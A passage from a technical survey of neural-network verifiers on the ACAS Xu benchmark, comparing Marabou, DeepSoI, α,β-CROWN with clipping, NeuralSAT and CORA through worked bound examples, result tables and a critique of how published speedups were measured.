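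An attempt that runs out of time is wasted, however. In their 2020 paper on parallel verification, Wu and colleagues prove that on UNSAT instances fewer than one attempt in k times out, provided that the search starts with at least k parts. Each failure creates k new attempts, so with k = 4, a search with ten failures makes 41 attempts. Failures can still take up most of the time, because a failed attempt uses its whole time budget and a successful one may finish almost at once.

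### Marabou against Reluplex

The developers compared the two programs on the 180 instances of properties 1 to 4, with a one-hour limit. They published the times only as a plot. Marabou ran in divide-and-conquer mode on four cores, so the plot combines the effects of the new engine, the new bounds, the input splitting and the extra cores.

In the same tests, Marabou was generally slower than ReluVal on four cores, which Marabou's developers took as a sign that it needed more reasoning about the whole network. Marabou sped up more with additional cores, and with 64 it was faster than ReluVal on average. With 64 cores, both programs solved all the instances within two hours, except for a few on which ReluVal crashed.

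Tran and colleagues ran Marabou with and without divide and conquer when they tested NNV on properties 3 and 4. These are the total times in seconds for all 45 networks. The figures for Marabou without divide and conquer are calculated from the speed ratios they report.

| Program | Property 3 | Property 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 28,454 | 11,880 |
| Marabou, undivided | about 19,500 | about 8,500 |
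| Marabou, divide and conquer | 111,880 | 25,110 |
| ReluVal | 416 | 27 |

Neither Reluplex nor undivided Marabou runs in parallel, so the first two rows best isolate the effect of the rebuilding, which cut the time by about 30%. The divide-and-conquer mode took three to six times as long as the undivided search, even with four cores. ReluVal was much faster than all of them.

The mode did better on properties 1 and 2, where *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* found it more efficient than both Reluplex and undivided Marabou. The size of the input boxes probably explains the difference. Many neurons are unstable over the large box of properties 1 and 2, and dividing it makes some of them stable. The boxes of properties 3 and 4 are already small, so dividing them helps less, and the failed attempts take just as long.

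The gain may also be larger on harder instances. On properties 5, 6, 9 and 10, Marabou was 6 to 10 times as fast in the laptop tests by Bak and colleagues as Reluplex had been in 2017. The two sets of tests ran on different computers, so part of the difference may come from the hardware.

### Splitting for eight cores

In 2020, Wu and colleagues tested several ways of dividing the work, which they called Split-and-Conquer. The search now started with one part per core, and the initial time budget for an ACAS Xu network was about 30 seconds.

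Marabou also gained an option to divide the problem by fixing neurons instead of halving input ranges. A good division produces two parts of similar difficulty. For example, if one split gives parts that take 10 and 300 seconds and another gives parts that take 150 and 160, the total work is the same, but two cores finish the second pair in 160 seconds instead of 300.

To find balanced splits cheaply, Wu and colleagues defined the polarity of a neuron whose input lies between a and b, with a negative and b positive:

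(a + b)/(b − a)

A range from −1 to 3 has polarity 0.5, and a range from −2 to 2 has polarity 0. Among the first 5% of the undecided neurons, in layer order, Marabou splits on the one whose polarity is closest to zero. It can also use polarity to choose which case to search first. If the polarity is positive, it starts with the active case, because the wider part of the range is more likely to contain a counterexample.

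The last technique, iterative propagation, tries to fix unbalanced neurons before the main search. Marabou temporarily restricts a neuron to the smaller side of its range and gives the solver two seconds to look for a counterexample there. If the solver proves that side has none, Marabou permanently fixes the neuron to the other side. It keeps making passes through the neurons until a full pass fixes none.

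Wu and colleagues ran these versions on the 180 ACAS Xu instances, with a wall-clock limit of one hour per instance. Times are totals in seconds for the solved instances.

| Version | Cores | SAT solved | Time | UNSAT solved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 1 | 40 | 17,224 | 101 | 57,398 |
| ReLU splitting | 8 | 45 | 5,009 | 125 | 45,036 |
| Input splitting | 8 | 45 | 4,884 | 130 | 48,954 |
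| Input splitting, polarity order | 8 | 45 | 5,480 | 131 | 51,413 |
| Input splitting, iterative propagation | 8 | 45 | 8,419 | 130 | 50,828 |
| Input splitting, both additions | 8 | 45 | 7,244 | 131 | 53,717 |

Input splitting on eight cores solved 34 more instances than the undivided version on one core. If each unfinished proof counts as one hour, the total time for UNSAT instances fell from about 179,800 seconds to 66,950, a factor of 2.7. The real factor is probably larger, since the one-core version left 34 proofs unfinished and the eight-core version only five. Even so, eight cores busy for 66,950 seconds use about three times as much core time as one core running for 179,800.

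Wu and colleagues did not test the divided search on one core, so the table does not show how much of the gain came from running in parallel and how much from splitting the box. Input splitting did somewhat better than ReLU splitting on these networks. Of the other two techniques, polarity order added one proof, and iterative propagation added none while making the SAT instances much slower.

Wu and colleagues separately tested the effect of adding cores. They took five of the hardest UNSAT instances that Marabou could solve in under two hours on four cores, and ran them on up to 1,000 cloud workers. Solve times fell steadily past a hundred workers and levelled off only when the runs took a few minutes. The search divides well among workers, but this speedup comes from using more hardware.

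Neurify, also running on eight cores in this test, took 11 seconds per proof, compared with 377 for Marabou with input splitting. Marabou was more reliable on SAT instances, finding all 45 counterexamples, six more than Neurify.

### Minimizing the total violation

Reluplex's repairs can cycle until the program reaches the repair limit and splits. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022) replaced the repairs with a search called DeepSoI, which keeps the linear constraints satisfied while trying to reduce the total error of the ReLUs.

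DeepSoI uses the full relaxation, including the sloping upper line that Reluplex's published rules lack. Every ReLU output f is therefore at least 0 and at least as large as the ReLU input b. The error of the neuron is

min(f − b, f)

The first term is zero if the neuron behaves as an active ReLU, and the second is zero if it behaves as an inactive one. If the errors of all neurons add up to zero, the point is a genuine counterexample.

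A linear solver cannot minimize this sum directly because each neuron has a choice of two terms. DeepSoI picks one term for each neuron, which leaves an ordinary linear cost, and proceeds as follows:

1. Find a point that satisfies the relaxation. If there is none, this part of the problem contains no counterexample.
2. Choose the terms that match this point and minimize their sum.
3. If the minimum is zero, report SAT.
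4. Otherwise, switch the term of one random neuron and minimize again. Keep the switch if the cost falls. If the cost rises, keep it with a probability that shrinks as the increase grows.
5. After a set number of rejected switches, two by default, stop and split on a neuron.

DeepSoI sometimes accepts a higher cost so that it doesn't get stuck at a point where every single switch makes things worse.

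The one-neuron network from earlier, which outputs max(0, x) − x/2 for x between −1 and 3, shows how this works. Suppose we claim that the output stays below 0.6. A violation needs f − b/2 ≥ 0.6, and the relaxation requires f ≤ 3(b + 1)/4. If DeepSoI first treats the neuron as inactive, it minimizes f and gets 0.3, at b = −0.6. That point is not a counterexample, because an input of −0.6 should give f = 0. After switching to the active term, DeepSoI minimizes f − b and reaches zero, for example at b = f = 1.2. Running the network on x = 1.2 gives 0.6, so the claim is false.

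Marabou also uses the search to choose splits. It keeps a running average of how much the total error changes when it switches each neuron, and splits on the neuron with the largest average. Near the top of the search tree, where it has too little information to do this, it uses a fixed rule.

Wu and colleagues tested DeepSoI on 990 instances from image classifiers and a vision system for taxiing aircraft, but not on ACAS Xu. Each run had one thread and an hour of CPU time. DeepSoI raised the number solved from 463 to 711, and the new splitting rule raised it to 730. Since every version also started from the same bounds, these gains come from the search itself. However, the runs used Gurobi as the linear solver, not Marabou's own simplex engine.

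The advantage also depended on the time limit. ERAN, which combines bounds with Gurobi, solved more instances than DeepSoI at limits under about 30 seconds. Wu and colleagues suggest that on easy problems it may be better to split early than to spend time searching at each step. We therefore can't infer from these results how much DeepSoI helps on ACAS Xu, where some verifiers already needed only seconds for most instances.

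### Marabou 2.0

*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a largely rewritten program in which DeepSoI has replaced the Reluplex procedure as the default. Marabou's online documentation also lists DeepSoI as the default mode.

The simplex engine became faster because splitting on a ReLU no longer adds an equation. Adding one during the search meant recomputing the whole tableau. Marabou 2.0 instead introduces a variable a = f − b for each ReLU at the start, where b is the ReLU's input and f is its output. Since neither a nor f can be negative, setting the upper bound of a to 0 makes the neuron active, and setting the upper bound of f to 0 makes it inactive. Each split now changes only a bound, which is easy to undo before trying the other case. Wu and colleagues found that this cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half. A new data structure also made the bound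 tightening before the search about 60 times as fast.

The largest change to the bounds is that Marabou passes linear bounds through the whole network at each new step in the search, using DeepPoly's relaxation by default. In parallel mode, Marabou 2.0 by default splits input ranges on networks with ten or fewer inputs, including the five-input ACAS Xu networks, and splits neurons on networks with more inputs.

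Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 instances, using one core and an hour of CPU time for each. Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. Neither version used an outside solver, so the improvement comes from Marabou's own algorithms and code. Median memory use fell from 604 to 57 megabytes.

This test leaves out the standard ACAS Xu properties. One of its four groups uses an ACAS Xu network, but it tests whether certain patterns of active neurons always lead to the same advisory. Another group uses robot-navigation networks, which also have few inputs. For one of these networks, the early version failed to finish five proofs within an hour, while Marabou 2.0 completed them in 6 to 14 minutes each. It was slower on some SAT instances, and on one the time rose from 0.1 to 10.5 seconds.

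Marabou's own papers therefore don't compare Reluplex directly with Marabou 2.0 on the standard instances. Multiplying the gains from the separate tests would not give a reliable overall figure, because each test used different problems.

### Proofs that can be checked

When a set of linear constraints has no solution, simplex can produce a short certificate that a much simpler program can check, an advantage that isn't reflected in solve times. The certificate is a list of multipliers for the equations. Suppose the equations are u − v = 0 and v + w = 0, and both u and w must be at least 1. Multiplying each equation by 1 and adding them gives u + w = 0, which is impossible. The checker only has to repeat this arithmetic and compare the result with the bounds.

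*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added such certificates to Marabou and tested them on the 180 ACAS Xu instances. Only the 135 UNSAT instances can have a complete proof, and according to the Marabou 2.0 paper, the program produced one for 113 of them. The proofs had more than 1.46 million final cases in total, or about 13,000 per proof. Marabou's own checker confirmed over 99.99% of the cases, and a separate SMT solver confirmed the rest.

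Marabou's certificates reduce but don't eliminate the risk from rounding errors, which had cast doubt on some of Reluplex's answers. They don't cover the simplifications Marabou makes before the search, and in the 2024 version they were not available in parallel mode.

The certificates can also save time. *PICID* (2025) uses them to find which splits a contradiction depends on. If Marabou has split on eight neurons but the proof needs only two of those splits, PICID records that this pair can never lead to a counterexample. Marabou can then skip every other case that contains the same pair.

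### Is simplex still what solves the instances?

Marabou 2.0 can finish a case either when the propagated bounds show that no violation is possible or when the linear solver finds that the constraints contradict each other. Wu and colleagues don't report how often each happens on ACAS Xu, or how many instances Marabou could solve with either part switched off, so the papers don't show how much each part contributes.

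The reported settings and results suggest that Marabou solves the ACAS Xu networks mostly through bounds and splitting. For networks with ten inputs or fewer, the 2020 version turned on symbolic bounds and lowered the repair limit from 20 to 1. Marabou then split a neuron after a single repair, largely abandoning Reluplex's idea of delaying splits. The developers chose these settings by trying combinations on a small sample of instances. Neurify's results support the same conclusion, because it proved slightly more ACAS Xu instances than Marabou in a fraction of the time, without using a linear solver on them.

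Simplex still seems to find some bounds that DeepPoly's propagation misses. In their 2022 paper, Wu and colleagues used Marabou's own engine to test letting DeepSoI make more attempts before each split. Raising the limit from one rejected switch to three halved the average number of search steps on 95 UNSAT instances, from 12,948 to 6,122, and reduced the average time from 98 to 84 seconds. They believe the extra attempts helped because simplex found such bounds along the way. Those instances came from image networks, where input splitting is much less effective than on ACAS Xu.

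The name "simplex" also fits recent versions of Marabou less well than it fit Reluplex. Users can have Gurobi solve the linear problems, in which case Marabou's own engine does little of the solving. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) classes both Marabou and α,β-CROWN, which runs on graphics processors, as branch-and-bound verifiers, and adds the same new technique to each. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to choose splits by looking ahead that can be built into any branch-and-bound verifier.

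## How do GPU branch-and-bound verifiers solve these instances?

α,β-CROWN is a branch-and-bound verifier that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), where it can bound thousands of regions at the same time. A team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign develops it. The name combines three methods: CROWN computes linear bounds, α tightens them by adjusting the relaxation, and β takes account of splits on neurons.

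On ACAS Xu, the program relies almost entirely on CROWN. Its developers set it to split input ranges, as ReluVal does, so it doesn't use β, and it starts α only after 20 seconds. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues report in *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) that, with an addition called clipping, the program proved all 139 UNSAT instances of the competition set in about one second each on average.

### CROWN: from the output back to the inputs

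ReluVal and Neurify start at the inputs and carry two expressions per neuron forward through the network. CROWN starts at the output and works backwards. To find a lower bound on a difference between two scores, it takes these steps:

1. Write the difference as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each unstable ReLU by a straight line. Use a lower line if the neuron's weight in the sum is positive and the upper line if it is negative.
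3. Replace each neuron's input by its own weighted sum of the layer before, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs are left.

The result is one linear expression in the five inputs that never exceeds the true difference. As with ReluVal's expressions, its lowest value over a box is easy to find. Property 3 needs four such expressions, one for each turning advisory. The verifier is done with a region once the lowest value of any one of the four is positive there.

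Collecting the terms before choosing a line avoids an error in Neurify's bounds. In the earlier example, two neurons compute h + 2 and h + 1 from the same unstable neuron h, and Neurify's upper bound for their difference is 1.5. CROWN subtracts first, so h cancels and the difference is exactly 1. DPNeurifyFV does this for up to 20 neurons, and CROWN does it for every neuron whose terms cancel during the backward pass.

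The backward pass takes more computation than a forward one because CROWN needs each neuron's range to draw the lines. To get those ranges, it first runs the same procedure for the neurons of every hidden layer in turn. On an ACAS Xu network, a full pass takes roughly 200 times as much arithmetic as running the network once, compared with about 12 times for ReluVal's symbolic intervals.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a network that has two inputs, x1 between −1 and 2 and x2 between −2 and 1. Its two hidden neurons receive

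- z1 = x1 − 7x2 + 6, which ranges from −2 to 22
- z2 = 5x1 − x2 − 7, which ranges from −13 to 5

and the output is max(0, z1) − max(0, z2). Its true lowest value is −1, at x1 = 2 and x2 = 1.

Both neurons are unstable. The second has a negative weight in the output, so CROWN uses its upper line, 5(z2 + 13)/18. The first has a positive weight and needs a lower line. The usual relaxation offers two, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, but every line y ≥ αx with a slope α between 0 and 1 is also valid. The bound is therefore

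output ≥ αz1 − 5(z2 + 13)/18

With a slope of 0, the first term vanishes. Substituting the formula for z2 gives −5(5x1 − x2 + 6)/18, which falls to −5 at x1 = 2 and x2 = −2. With a slope of 1, the bound is

(78 − 7x1 − 121x2)/18

and its lowest value is about −3.17, at x1 = 2 and x2 = 1. The better slope is enough to prove that the output stays above −4, which the slope of 0 can't do without a split.

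### α: choosing the slope

Plain CROWN sets the slope to 1 if the positive part of the neuron's range is wider than the negative part, and to 0 otherwise. This rule picks the right slope for the network above, but sometimes the best slope is between 0 and 1.

The one-neuron network from earlier, which outputs max(0, x) − x/2 for x between −1 and 3, is such a case. A lower line with slope α gives the bound (α − 0.5)x:

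| Slope | Lower bound for the output | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | x = 3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | everywhere |
| 0.75 (Neurify's line) | −0.25 | x = −1 |
| 1 (CROWN's rule) | −0.5 | x = −1 |

The slope of 0.5 gives the exact answer, which is enough to prove without a split that the output stays above −0.1. Neurify needed one split and ReluVal needed two.

α-CROWN looks for the best slopes by gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes each slope a little in the direction that raises the bound. At α = 1, the lowest point is x = −1, where the bound equals 0.5 − α. Lowering α by 0.1 therefore raises the bound by 0.1, and five such steps reach the optimum. If α fell below 0.5, the lowest point would move to x = 3, where the bound is 3(α − 0.5), and the next step would push α up again. The program can stop at any time, because every slope along the way gives a valid bound.

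In a network with 300 neurons, α-CROWN adjusts all the slopes together. The best slopes for one bound are usually not the best for another, so ideally each neuron would have its own set of slopes for the layers before it. The *Bound Options* documentation page for auto_LiRPA, the library that computes α,β-CROWN's bounds, describes an option in which all neurons in a layer share one set, which saves memory but makes the bounds slightly looser.

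Each step of gradient ascent requires a new bound calculation, so ten steps take at least ten times as long as plain CROWN. A verifier could instead use that time to bound ten smaller regions, which may work better on a network with five inputs.

### β: keeping to the case at hand

β matters for ReLU splitting. Suppose a verifier splits on the first neuron of the two-input network and considers the case where it is inactive. The output is then −max(0, z2), and the upper line gives the bound −5(z2 + 13)/18. Plain CROWN takes the minimum of this expression over the whole box and again gets −5, at x1 = 2 and x2 = −2. But z1 is 22 at that point, so the point doesn't belong to the case.

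*Beta-CROWN* (2021) solves this problem by adding a multiple of the split condition to the bound, in this case βz1, where β ≥ 0. At points inside the case, z1 is at most zero, so the term can only lower the bound, which remains valid. At points outside the case, z1 is positive and the term raises the bound, so these points no longer determine the minimum. The result is −3.17 for β = 1 and −2.78 for the best value, β = 25/18. The program finds β and the slopes together by gradient ascent.

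The multipliers also show when a case is empty, meaning that no input belongs to it. In this network, the second neuron can't be active when the first is inactive. If a verifier tries that combination, increasing the multipliers raises the lower bound without limit, which can only happen if the case is empty. *Beta-CROWN* explains that plain bound propagation misses many empty cases, so a verifier that relies on it is incomplete unless it adds a computationally demanding check.

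Even with the best β, the lower bound in the example is below the true lowest output, which is 0. The remaining error comes from the second neuron's upper line, which is still based on a range in which z2 can reach 5. Zhou and colleagues note that β-CROWN could in theory tighten such ranges too, but doing so for every hidden neuron takes too long. Existing programs with ReLU splitting therefore compute the ranges once at the start and keep them.

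### Which parts run on ACAS Xu?

The developers' settings file for the 2023 competition shows which of these methods α,β-CROWN uses on ACAS Xu. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* reproduces it line by line. The main settings are:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Attempt to bound the whole box before branch and bound | off |
| Input splitting | on |
| Bounding method | CROWN |
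| Regions per batch | 1,000 |
| Choice of input to split | "naive" |
| Bounding method after 20 seconds | α-CROWN, 10 steps, shared slopes |
| Choice of input after 20 seconds | "sb" (smart branching) |
| Start of an attack during the search | after 80 seconds |
| Random starting points for attacks | 10,000 |

The input-splitting setting makes the program branch on the input domain "rather than unstable neurons", according to MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*. In *Support alpha-beta-CROWN configuration files*, Alberti added a second copy of the file to a platform that runs several verifiers. That copy has the comment "Split on input space" next to the branching method.

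The file also sets a number of steps for β-CROWN, but β has no role in this search. Its multipliers correspond to conditions on neurons, and input splitting creates no such conditions. Input splitting divides a box into two smaller boxes, and CROWN can compute the exact minimum of a linear expression over each.

In the first 20 seconds, the program doesn't use α either. It runs plain CROWN and splits the widest input range. Splitting by width is reasonable because the competition's networks take scaled inputs, whose ranges have comparable widths. After 20 seconds, smart branching uses the coefficients in CROWN's linear bound, much as ReluVal multiplies each input's slope by the width of its range.

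The method is close to ReluVal's, but α,β-CROWN's bounds are tighter because it keeps a sloping line at each unstable neuron and lets terms cancel as it propagates bounds backward through the network. It also bounds many regions at once. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA List, also splits inputs on small networks but splits neurons on larger ones, according to the descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues collected from the 2025 teams.

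### Thousands of regions at a time

Bounding a region with CROWN is mostly matrix multiplication. The network's weights are the same for every region, and only the boxes and the lines at the unstable neurons differ. A GPU can therefore stack the calculations for many regions and run them together. Each round of α,β-CROWN's branch and bound handles up to 1,000 regions.

Reluplex's search is much harder to run this way. Each pivot depends on the result of the previous one, and different branches need different pivots, so a thousand branches would not perform the same operations at the same time.

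Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) say in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that a GPU can process tens of thousands of regions simultaneously. Large batches help only when there are enough regions to fill them. The search starts with a single box and takes ten rounds to reach 1,000 regions if every region needs a split.

Zhou and colleagues measured a long run on one of the hardest ACAS Xu instances, in which α,β-CROWN without clipping went through 5,474,527 regions in 19.2 seconds, or about 285,000 per second. Reluplex made three or four splits per second. A region and a Reluplex split are different units of work, but the gap is so wide that α,β-CROWN can examine many more regions than Reluplex had branches and still finish sooner.

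### Clipping: cutting away what is already proved

Branch and bound normally uses CROWN's linear expression only to compute its lowest value over the box. If that value is too low to prove the property, it discards the expression and splits the box. Clip-and-Verify, which the team added to α,β-CROWN in 2025, uses the expression before splitting to remove parts of the box where the property is certain to hold.

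Suppose the claim about the two-input network is that its output stays above −2.5. With a slope of 1, CROWN's bound is (78 − 7x1 − 121x2)/18. Its lowest value, −3.17, is too low to prove the claim for the whole box. However, the bound is above −2.5 wherever

7x1 + 121x2 < 123

so the claim already holds at all of those points. At the remaining points, the left side is at least 123. Since x1 is at most 2, x2 must be at least 109/121, or about 0.90. Since x2 is at most 1, x1 must be at least 2/7, or about 0.29. The smallest box around the remaining points has only 2% of the original area. CROWN's lower bound on this box is about −1.08, which proves the claim without a split.

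Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. It needs only one short formula for each input, like the two above. The result is also a box, so the rest of the program can stay the same. One forerunner they name is nnenum's simple contraction, which uses a single constraint to shrink a zonotope's box.

Splitting the box first and then clipping each half with the parent's expression often produces smaller boxes than clipping the parent and then splitting it.

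Complete clipping tightens the ranges of individual hidden neurons directly. In the β example, the first neuron is inactive, and the remaining error came from assuming that z2 could reach 5. Since z1 is at most zero here, z2 can't exceed z2 − 5z1. Substituting the formulas for z1 and z2 turns this into 34x2 − 37, which is at most −3. The second neuron is therefore inactive too, and the lower bound for the output rises from −2.78 to the exact value of 0.

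The multiplier of 5 plays the same role as β, but complete clipping doesn't need gradient ascent to find it. With one constraint, the best multiplier is either zero or a value at which an input's coefficient becomes zero. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so there are at most five such values to sort and compare. With several constraints, the program adjusts one multiplier at a time, which is fast but may miss the best combination.

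A linear solver could do the same job as complete clipping, but much more slowly. Zhou and colleagues compared complete clipping with Gurobi on a hard ACAS Xu instance that involved 30 million small linear problems. Complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round, with an average error of 0.00085 in the bounds. Gurobi, limited to ten simplex steps, took 2.47 seconds and had a similar error of 0.0007. Limiting it to one step only reduced the time to 2.08 seconds, because Gurobi spent most of the time preparing the problem. PDLP, a Google solver that uses a different algorithm, was no faster and often failed to return a valid bound within the same limits.

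### The ACAS Xu results with and without clipping

Zhou and colleagues ran the four versions of α,β-CROWN below with a limit of 120 seconds per instance. The times are totals in seconds, not means.

| Version | Proofs | Total time | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 138 | 280.51 | 7,154,387 |
| Relaxed clipping | 139 | 151.37 | 3,124,100 |
| Relaxed clipping after the split | 139 | 150.25 | 2,557,715 |
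| Complete clipping | 139 | 168.57 | 1,533,068 |

The fastest version averages 1.08 seconds per proof. The table appears to cover only UNSAT instances, since its total of 139 matches the number of UNSAT instances among the competition's 186. It therefore does not show how quickly the program finds counterexamples.

The times for individual instances show a different pattern from the total, which clipping seems to cut almost in half. Zhou and colleagues report times in seconds, separately for two hard instances, numbers 65 and 73, and as averages for the rest.

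| Version | Others: mean time | Others: mean regions | No. 73: time | No. 73: regions | No. 65: time | No. 65: regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 1.03 | 12,615 | 19.19 | 5,474,527 | timeout | – |
| Relaxed clipping | 1.01 | 6,759 | 2.74 | 291,855 | 9.18 | 1,876,495 |
| Relaxed clipping after the split | 1.03 | 6,468 | 2.64 | 229,755 | 7.65 | 1,416,479 |
| Complete clipping | 1.10 | 6,350 | 3.57 | 112,431 | 6.90 | 531,381 |

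On the other 137 instances, clipping halves the number of regions but leaves the time unchanged. At 285,000 regions per second, 12,615 regions would take less than 0.05 seconds, so nearly all of the one-second solve time must be overhead, such as starting the program and loading the network. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) treats the number of subproblems as a good approximation of the solve time, which works for long searches but not for most of these instances.

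The total for the version without clipping also seems to include the timeout. The 137 easier instances at 1.03 seconds each and the 19 seconds for number 73 add up to about 160 seconds. The published total is higher by 120 seconds, exactly the time limit, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as the time for verified instances only. On the 138 instances that both versions solved, clipping after the split would then have reduced the time by 11%, from about 160 to 143 seconds. The source of the total without clipping is uncertain, because a mark in the table attributes it to the 2024 competition, while the appendix describes tests of all the tools on equal-cost hardware with an RTX 4090 GPU.

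The gain is much clearer on the two hard instances. Number 73 took a seventh of the time, and number 65, which had timed out, took less than ten seconds. If the numbering starts at zero and runs through the 45 networks of property 1 and then those of property 2, these instances are property 2 on N4,2 and N3,3. Bak and colleagues found that property 2 holds only on those two networks. Neurify and DPNeurifyFV each left two proofs unfinished in their tests on the 180 instances, possibly the same two.

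On N4,2, exact enumeration cuts the same input box into 484,555 linear pieces. If number 73 is this instance, plain input splitting needed 11 times as many regions as there are pieces, and complete clipping needed fewer than a quarter as many. A region can contain several pieces if its bounds are tight enough, but where the margin is narrow, a search that can only cut parallel to the axes may have to divide a single piece many times. Clipping helps because it discards the proved part of a box immediately instead of separating it by repeated halving.

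These times also suggest that α contributes very little on ACAS Xu. Without clipping, the program finished number 73 just before α would have started, and the average for the easier instances is far below 20 seconds. Number 65 is the only proof on which α probably ran for long, and the program still timed out. This assumes that Zhou and colleagues kept the 20-second setting from the 2023 file, as they say they used the same configuration as in the respective competition.

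Complete clipping examined 40% fewer regions than relaxed clipping after the split, but took 18 seconds longer in total. Its extra work per region saved time only on number 65. Relaxed clipping is simpler and is the better choice for a set where most searches end almost immediately.

These instances can be solved in seconds without a GPU. In the same comparison, nnenum, which uses only CPUs, completed all 139 proofs in 213.41 seconds, an average of 1.5 seconds each. This result is based on data from the 2021 competition.

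The benefits of clipping and large batches are easier to see on harder problems with few inputs. Li and colleagues present α,β-CROWN as a tool for checking neural network controllers, for example to prove that a controller always returns a system to a stable state. Zhou and colleagues tested one such problem, a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, with a time limit of three days. The version without clipping timed out. Relaxed clipping took 58 hours and 2.6 billion regions, and complete clipping took 22 hours and 1.1 billion. In a search this long, start-up time is negligible, and complete clipping saves more time than its extra computation takes.

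### NeuralSAT and CORA

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, combines bound propagation with clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. It treats the state of each neuron, active or inactive, as a true-or-false variable. When the bounds show that a combination of states can't lead to a counterexample, NeuralSAT records a clause that rules out that combination.

If neuron 3 can't be active while neuron 7 is inactive, the clause is "neuron 3 is inactive or neuron 7 is active". When the search later makes neuron 3 active, the program can set neuron 7 to active without trying the other case. Reluplex's conflict analysis used contradictions to decide how far to backtrack. A stored clause also keeps the search from repeating the same contradiction in other branches. PICID later brought a similar idea to Marabou.

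According to the team's description in the report by Kaulen and colleagues, NeuralSAT uses Gurobi for linear problems and runs without tuning for individual benchmarks, whereas α,β-CROWN's developers wrote a settings file for ACAS Xu. Clauses about neurons can help only when the search splits on neurons, so they are probably less useful on these networks than on image classifiers.

CORA, a MATLAB program from the Technical University of Munich, encloses the possible outputs in zonotopes, which nnenum also uses, and computes many of them at once on a GPU. If the final zonotope overlaps the unsafe outputs, CORA splits the problem on inputs and neurons at the same time.

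CORA also uses the property to narrow the search. Some of the coefficients that describe the output zonotope still represent the network's inputs, so the condition for an unsafe output limits which inputs could cause one. CORA can shrink the input set to those inputs and repeat the calculation. Relaxed clipping has a similar purpose, but CORA works with zonotopes, while α,β-CROWN uses a separate linear bound for each output condition.

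The comparison by Zhou and colleagues includes both programs' ACAS Xu times, taken from the 2024 competition:

| Verifier | Proofs | Total time (s) | Mean per proof (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 138 | 1,316.85 | 9.5 |
| CORA | 134 | 1,566.80 | 11.7 |
| α,β-CROWN, relaxed clipping after the split | 139 | 150.25 | 1.1 |

NeuralSAT took about nine times as long per proof as α,β-CROWN with clipping, and CORA took about eleven times as long. These ratios don't isolate the algorithms' effect, because the α,β-CROWN run used newer software and probably a different GPU. When one program needs only about a second per proof, most of it overhead, a few extra seconds of start-up in another can produce a ratio this large even if both search equally fast.

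## How fair were the speed comparisons in the papers?

Most published speedups come from running a new verifier on several cores and Reluplex on one. Some are also averages dominated by a few easy instances. Correcting for both can reduce a speedup from hundreds of times to less than ten. However, verifiers have become so much faster since 2017 that no such correction comes close to cancelling the overall gain.

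### Five comparisons and their set-ups

Four of the comparisons in the table come from the papers on ReluVal, Neurify, NNV and nnenum. The fifth comes from *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which introduced NeuralSAT and ran GPU and CPU verifiers on one machine.

| Comparison | Cores | Instances | Time limit | Unfinished runs | Source of the rivals' times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
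| ReluVal with Reluplex | ReluVal 8 or 16, Reluplex 1 | 15 properties, 5 of them new | Varies by property, up to 48 hours | Counted at the limit and marked ">" | Rerun by ReluVal's developers |
| Neurify with ReluVal and Reluplex | Neurify 8, ReluVal 8 or 16, Reluplex 1 | The same 15 properties | 1 hour per instance for Neurify | Same as for ReluVal | Copied from the ReluVal paper |
| NNV with Reluplex | NNV 90 (exact) or 1 (over-approximate), Reluplex 1 | 17 selected instances | 24 hours for Reluplex | None for Reluplex; NNV's "unknown" answers count in the average | Rerun by NNV's developers |
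| nnenum with Marabou, Neurify, NNV and ERAN | 6-core laptop, 12 threads for nnenum and Marabou | 180, plus properties 5–10 | 10 minutes for the 180 | Left blank | Rerun by nnenum's developers |
| α,β-CROWN (GPU) with nnenum and Marabou (CPU) | 64-core processor and an RTX 4090 GPU | 186 | 15 minutes | Score zero | Rerun by NeuralSAT's developers |

Wang and colleagues evidently reran Reluplex for the ReluVal paper, since their Reluplex times differ from those Katz and colleagues reported. On properties 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, Reluplex took 12 to 24% longer in the rerun. A difference of that size between two computers hardly matters when the claimed speedup is 200-fold.

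The rerun time for property 8, 43,200.01 seconds, is suspiciously close to 12 hours. Reluplex took 40,102 seconds in Katz and colleagues' own test, so on a computer at least 12% slower it would have needed about 45,000 seconds or more. It probably reached a 12-hour limit that the table doesn't mark, in which case ReluVal's speedup on this property is more than the reported 1,069 times.

In the Neurify paper, the times for ReluVal and Reluplex match those in the ReluVal paper to the last digit, so Wang and colleagues must have copied them. Copying can hide differences in the set-up. ReluVal may have had twice as many cores as Neurify. Its time for property 2 also covers 34 networks, while Neurify's total of 178 instances adds up only if it ran that property on 36. Both differences would make Neurify look slower compared with ReluVal than it was.

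*Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) also compares its method with ACAS Xu times from another paper, but it says so and describes the computer used in that paper.

### How much of ReluVal's gain came from extra cores?

The ReluVal paper's abstract mentions a single 8-core machine, but its implementation section describes a server with 16 cores and 256 GB of memory. These could be the same computer, because many processors run two threads on each physical core, and an operating system may then list 8 cores as 16. The Neurify paper describes a server with 8 cores and 256 GB of memory, which would fit this explanation.

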